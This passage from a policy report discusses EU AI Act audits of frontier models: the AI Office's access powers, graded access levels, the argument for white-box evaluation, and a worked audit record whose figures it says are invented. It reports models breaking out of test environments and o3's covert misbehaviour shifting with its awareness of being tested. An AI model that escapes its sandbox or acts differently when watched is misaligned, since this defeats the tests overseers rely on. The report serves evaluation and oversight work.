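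In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). If written reasoning becomes less informative, methods that read activations will matter more to regulators.

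Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as late as January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information. The Commission had therefore made no compliance finding about either company, using dimensionality reduction or any other method. The published uses of dimensionality reduction closest to a compliance audit are in developers' own safety assessments, such as the evaluation-awareness measurements in Anthropic's system cards.

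The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. *Article 92*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, allows this when a developer's information is insufficient or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Office can demand, which can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. This access can include the model's weights and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, which should cover recording activations and steering. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what its evaluators did.

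With these powers, the AI Office could in principle use every method a developer's own researchers can. It is less clear whether it has enough people to do so. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The Commission can also appoint independent experts. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

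### Matching methods to access levels

The Code does not specify what access is appropriate for each evaluation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches each to one of the Code's terms for an appropriate measure. The last column of this table adds the methods an auditor could use at each level.

| Level | Matching term in the Code | Access to the model | Methods |
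|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Outputs, written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards | Clustering transcripts, SAE embeddings of outputs, PCA of test scores, maps of whole models |
| AL2 | State of the art | AL1 plus fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities | The same, plus training a model to reveal hidden abilities |
| AL3 | More innovative | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits | PCA, SAEs, NLAs and maps of activations, linear probes, steering |

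AL2 is much better than AL1 for measuring rare answers because it includes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering "yes" to a question. An auditor who samples 500 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing a "yes", but the log-probabilities show the 0.1% after a single query.

AL1 also includes checkpoints from different stages of training, which ordinary customers don't get. An auditor could ask each checkpoint the same questions to see when a behaviour appeared, but not what had changed inside the model.

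The boundary between AL2 and AL3 is less clear than the table suggests. The paper defines AL2 as grey-box access and counts some views of a model's activations as grey-box, but its detailed list for AL2 leaves activations out. An auditor who needs activations should therefore ask for them by name. The same applies to prefilling, one of the most successful tools in the audit games, which is not on any level's list.

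### The argument over white-box access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* draws on a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues to argue that black-box testing cannot efficiently cover the huge range of possible inputs and has been unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs). An evaluator with more access, who can read and change the model's activations, may find behaviour that no prompt in the test would produce.

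Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, bases its argument in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) on evaluation awareness. It describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

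This is good evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour, at least in o3. However, the experiment required control over the written reasoning, not access to activations, so by itself it supports a level of access between black-box and white-box. The argument for access to activations depends more on evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words, which Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview using NLAs and probes.

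Apollo Research proposes that external evaluators receive raw written reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer steers its model to reduce evaluation awareness during its own tests, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders should be able to do the same. It also proposes that outsiders generally have access equivalent to that of internal teams, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research would benefit from these changes, but the argument for equal access is still strong, because an outside evaluator who cannot steer a model cannot check a developer's report that steering changed the model's behaviour.

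The two proposals differ on whether white-box access is part of the state of the art. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* placed it beyond the state of the art in January 2026, partly because no external evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. Four months later, Apollo Research argued that the state of the art for studying loss of control should include it. The difference matters legally because the Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. The January classification may already be out of date, since a few embedded evaluators now see much more than outsiders used to.

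Goyal and colleagues' estimates of group gaps and the black-box successes in AuditBench showed that more access is not always the most useful thing to request. However, AuditBench did not examine whether models behaved differently because they recognised a test. An auditor should therefore explain why a particular question requires activations, instead of requesting the highest level of access by default.

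Developers worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets or use their access to reconstruct parts of a model. Even from log-probabilities, an evaluator can learn something about a model's design by using dimensionality reduction. A model typically computes its logits by multiplying its last activation by a fixed table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. If the activation has 5,120 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the lists of 100,000 logits can vary in at most 5,120 directions. An evaluator who collects more than 5,120 lists can count the directions with singular value decomposition and learn the size of the activation. Full lists of log-probabilities give almost the same information.

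Access to activations and gradients increases these risks, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs for each evaluator, confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's premises. Evaluators can also run many tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

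Such an interface could return summaries instead of full activations. For example, the developer could compute each response's position on an agreed axis and send the auditor one number instead of 5,120. This would reveal far less about the model, but the auditor could not search for unexpected directions and would have to trust the developer's calculation. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could explore the full activations on the developer's premises, then use the interface for routine monitoring.

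### External testing and US law

External testers have mostly relied on model outputs. OpenAI has given outside groups early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged external tests of autonomy, deception and hacking ability. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave the evaluator access to its most capable internal models, their raw written reasoning and a wide range of non-public information.

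METR's arrangement would allow an auditor to cluster transcripts or look for signs of evaluation awareness in the written reasoning. The access METR describes did not include activations, so an auditor could not have used PCA, NLAs or steering on these models. The developers also approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers of the public report could not check all of the evidence.

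Evaluators have also had limited time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, far less than 20 business days. In a week, an evaluator could probably apply an existing axis or SAE but would struggle to train an NLA, test it and investigate the results.

Apollo Research argues that evaluation awareness could undermine the aims of two US state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It links the problem in particular to SB 53's risk assessments. It also suggests that the federal government could include evaluation standards in its rules for buying AI for high-stakes uses, under the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. The government could then make access to activations a condition of sale, even if no general law required it.

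### A worked audit record

Suppose a developer updates a model from version 2.0 to version 2.1 and wants to treat the new version as similarly safe. An outside auditor with AL3 access checks whether the update has moved the model away from its usual persona. The auditor uses version 2.0 to build an Assistant Axis, the direction from role-played characters to the default assistant. The model and the numbers in this example are invented.

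The auditor sends the same scripted user messages to both versions and measures where the responses fall on the axis. The script is the same for both because user messages strongly influence a response's position. The auditor also gives both versions an identical set of role-played responses as a reference.

| Version | Ordinary conversations | Role-play reference | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
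| 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

Ordinary conversations have moved 1.4 units towards the role-play end. But the reference has moved 0.6 units in the same direction, even though its text has not changed, so the update seems to have shifted all the activations slightly. Subtracting this general shift leaves a change of 0.8 units, or 10% of the original distance.

The correction could also remove part of a real change of persona, if that change affects how the model processes every text. The auditor should therefore report both 1.4 and 0.8. The auditor also builds a second axis from version 2.1, and its cosine similarity with the first is 0.94. If the two axes had been very different, positions on the old axis might have meant something else in the new version.

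The table shows the full record. The last column gives the standard in the Code that each entry mainly supports.

| Entry | Record | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the update reduced the distance between ordinary conversations and role-play? Written down before the test | Internal validity |
| Version | Identifiers for the exact weights of 2.0 and 2.1, and their system prompt | Reproducibility |
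| Layer | 32 of 64, chosen before the test | Reproducibility |
| Tokens | Average over the final response in each conversation | Reproducibility |
| Prompts | 800 scripted conversations: 200 each on coding, writing, personal problems and the nature of AI | External validity |
| Sample size | 400 of the 800 conversations held out, with three responses from each version | Internal validity |
| Settings | Temperature 1 (how random the sampling is), same maximum length, same centring for both versions | Reproducibility |
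| Seeds | Three recorded sampling seeds for each conversation | Reproducibility |
| Baseline | Repeating the test on 2.0 gives a change of 0.1. A judge model finds no difference in persona between the transcripts | Internal validity |
| Held-out result | Distance falls by 0.8, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.3 | Internal validity |
| Intervention | Moving 2.1's activations back by 0.8 reduces harmful answers from 9% to 7% | Internal validity |
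| What it cannot show | Behaviour in long agentic sessions, or in conversations the model does not recognise as tests | External validity |

Several entries support more than one standard. Recording the layer lets someone else repeat the test, and choosing it in advance stops the auditor from trying all 64 layers and reporting the one with the largest change. The centring matters because subtracting each version's own average would remove the shift the auditor wants to measure.

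To calculate the interval, the auditor averages each version's three responses to each conversation, since responses to the same conversation are not independent. This leaves 400 differences between the versions. If their standard deviation is 4.0, the standard error is 4.0/√400, or 0.20. The role-play reference adds a standard error of 0.15, and the two combine to √(0.20² + 0.15²), or 0.25. The 95% interval is 0.8 ± 0.49, which is about 4% to 16% of the original distance. The change is probably real but could be small.

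For the intervention, the auditor uses 2,000 prompts designed to talk the model into a harmful persona. Version 2.0 gives harmful answers to 6% of them and version 2.1 to 9%. Moving version 2.1 back along the axis by 0.8 units reduces its rate to 7%, while moving it the same distance in each of 19 random directions gives rates between 8.0% and 10.1%. The shift along the axis may therefore account for about two-thirds of the increase.

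The record does not show whether the two versions recognised the scripted conversations as tests, or whether the update changed how readily the model does so. If it did, version 2.1 could differ from 2.0 in the audit but not in ordinary use, or the reverse. The developer could repeat the measurement on real conversations and give the auditor only the positions on the axis, to protect users' privacy. Long coding sessions would need their own test, since *ContextEcho* found substantial drift there in some models.

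Another auditor can repeat this work only if the developer keeps both versions of the model. The data needs little storage. At 5,120 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, the 2,400 averaged activations from the held-out conversations take up about 25 megabytes. Storing the activations for every token of 500-token responses would take about 12 gigabytes. The averages are enough to recalculate the result, but anyone who wants to try a different choice of tokens would need the larger file.

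The audit makes it harder for the developer to use the exception for similarly safe models, though it does not show that the developer has broken any rule. The rise in harmful answers from 6% to 9% is now a known difference between the versions, even if their benchmark scores are identical. The developer would have to argue that this rise does not materially increase a systemic risk, or bring in external evaluators and carry out the full assessment. A 10% shift along the axis without the rise in harmful answers would be a reason to investigate further, but weak grounds for refusing the exception.
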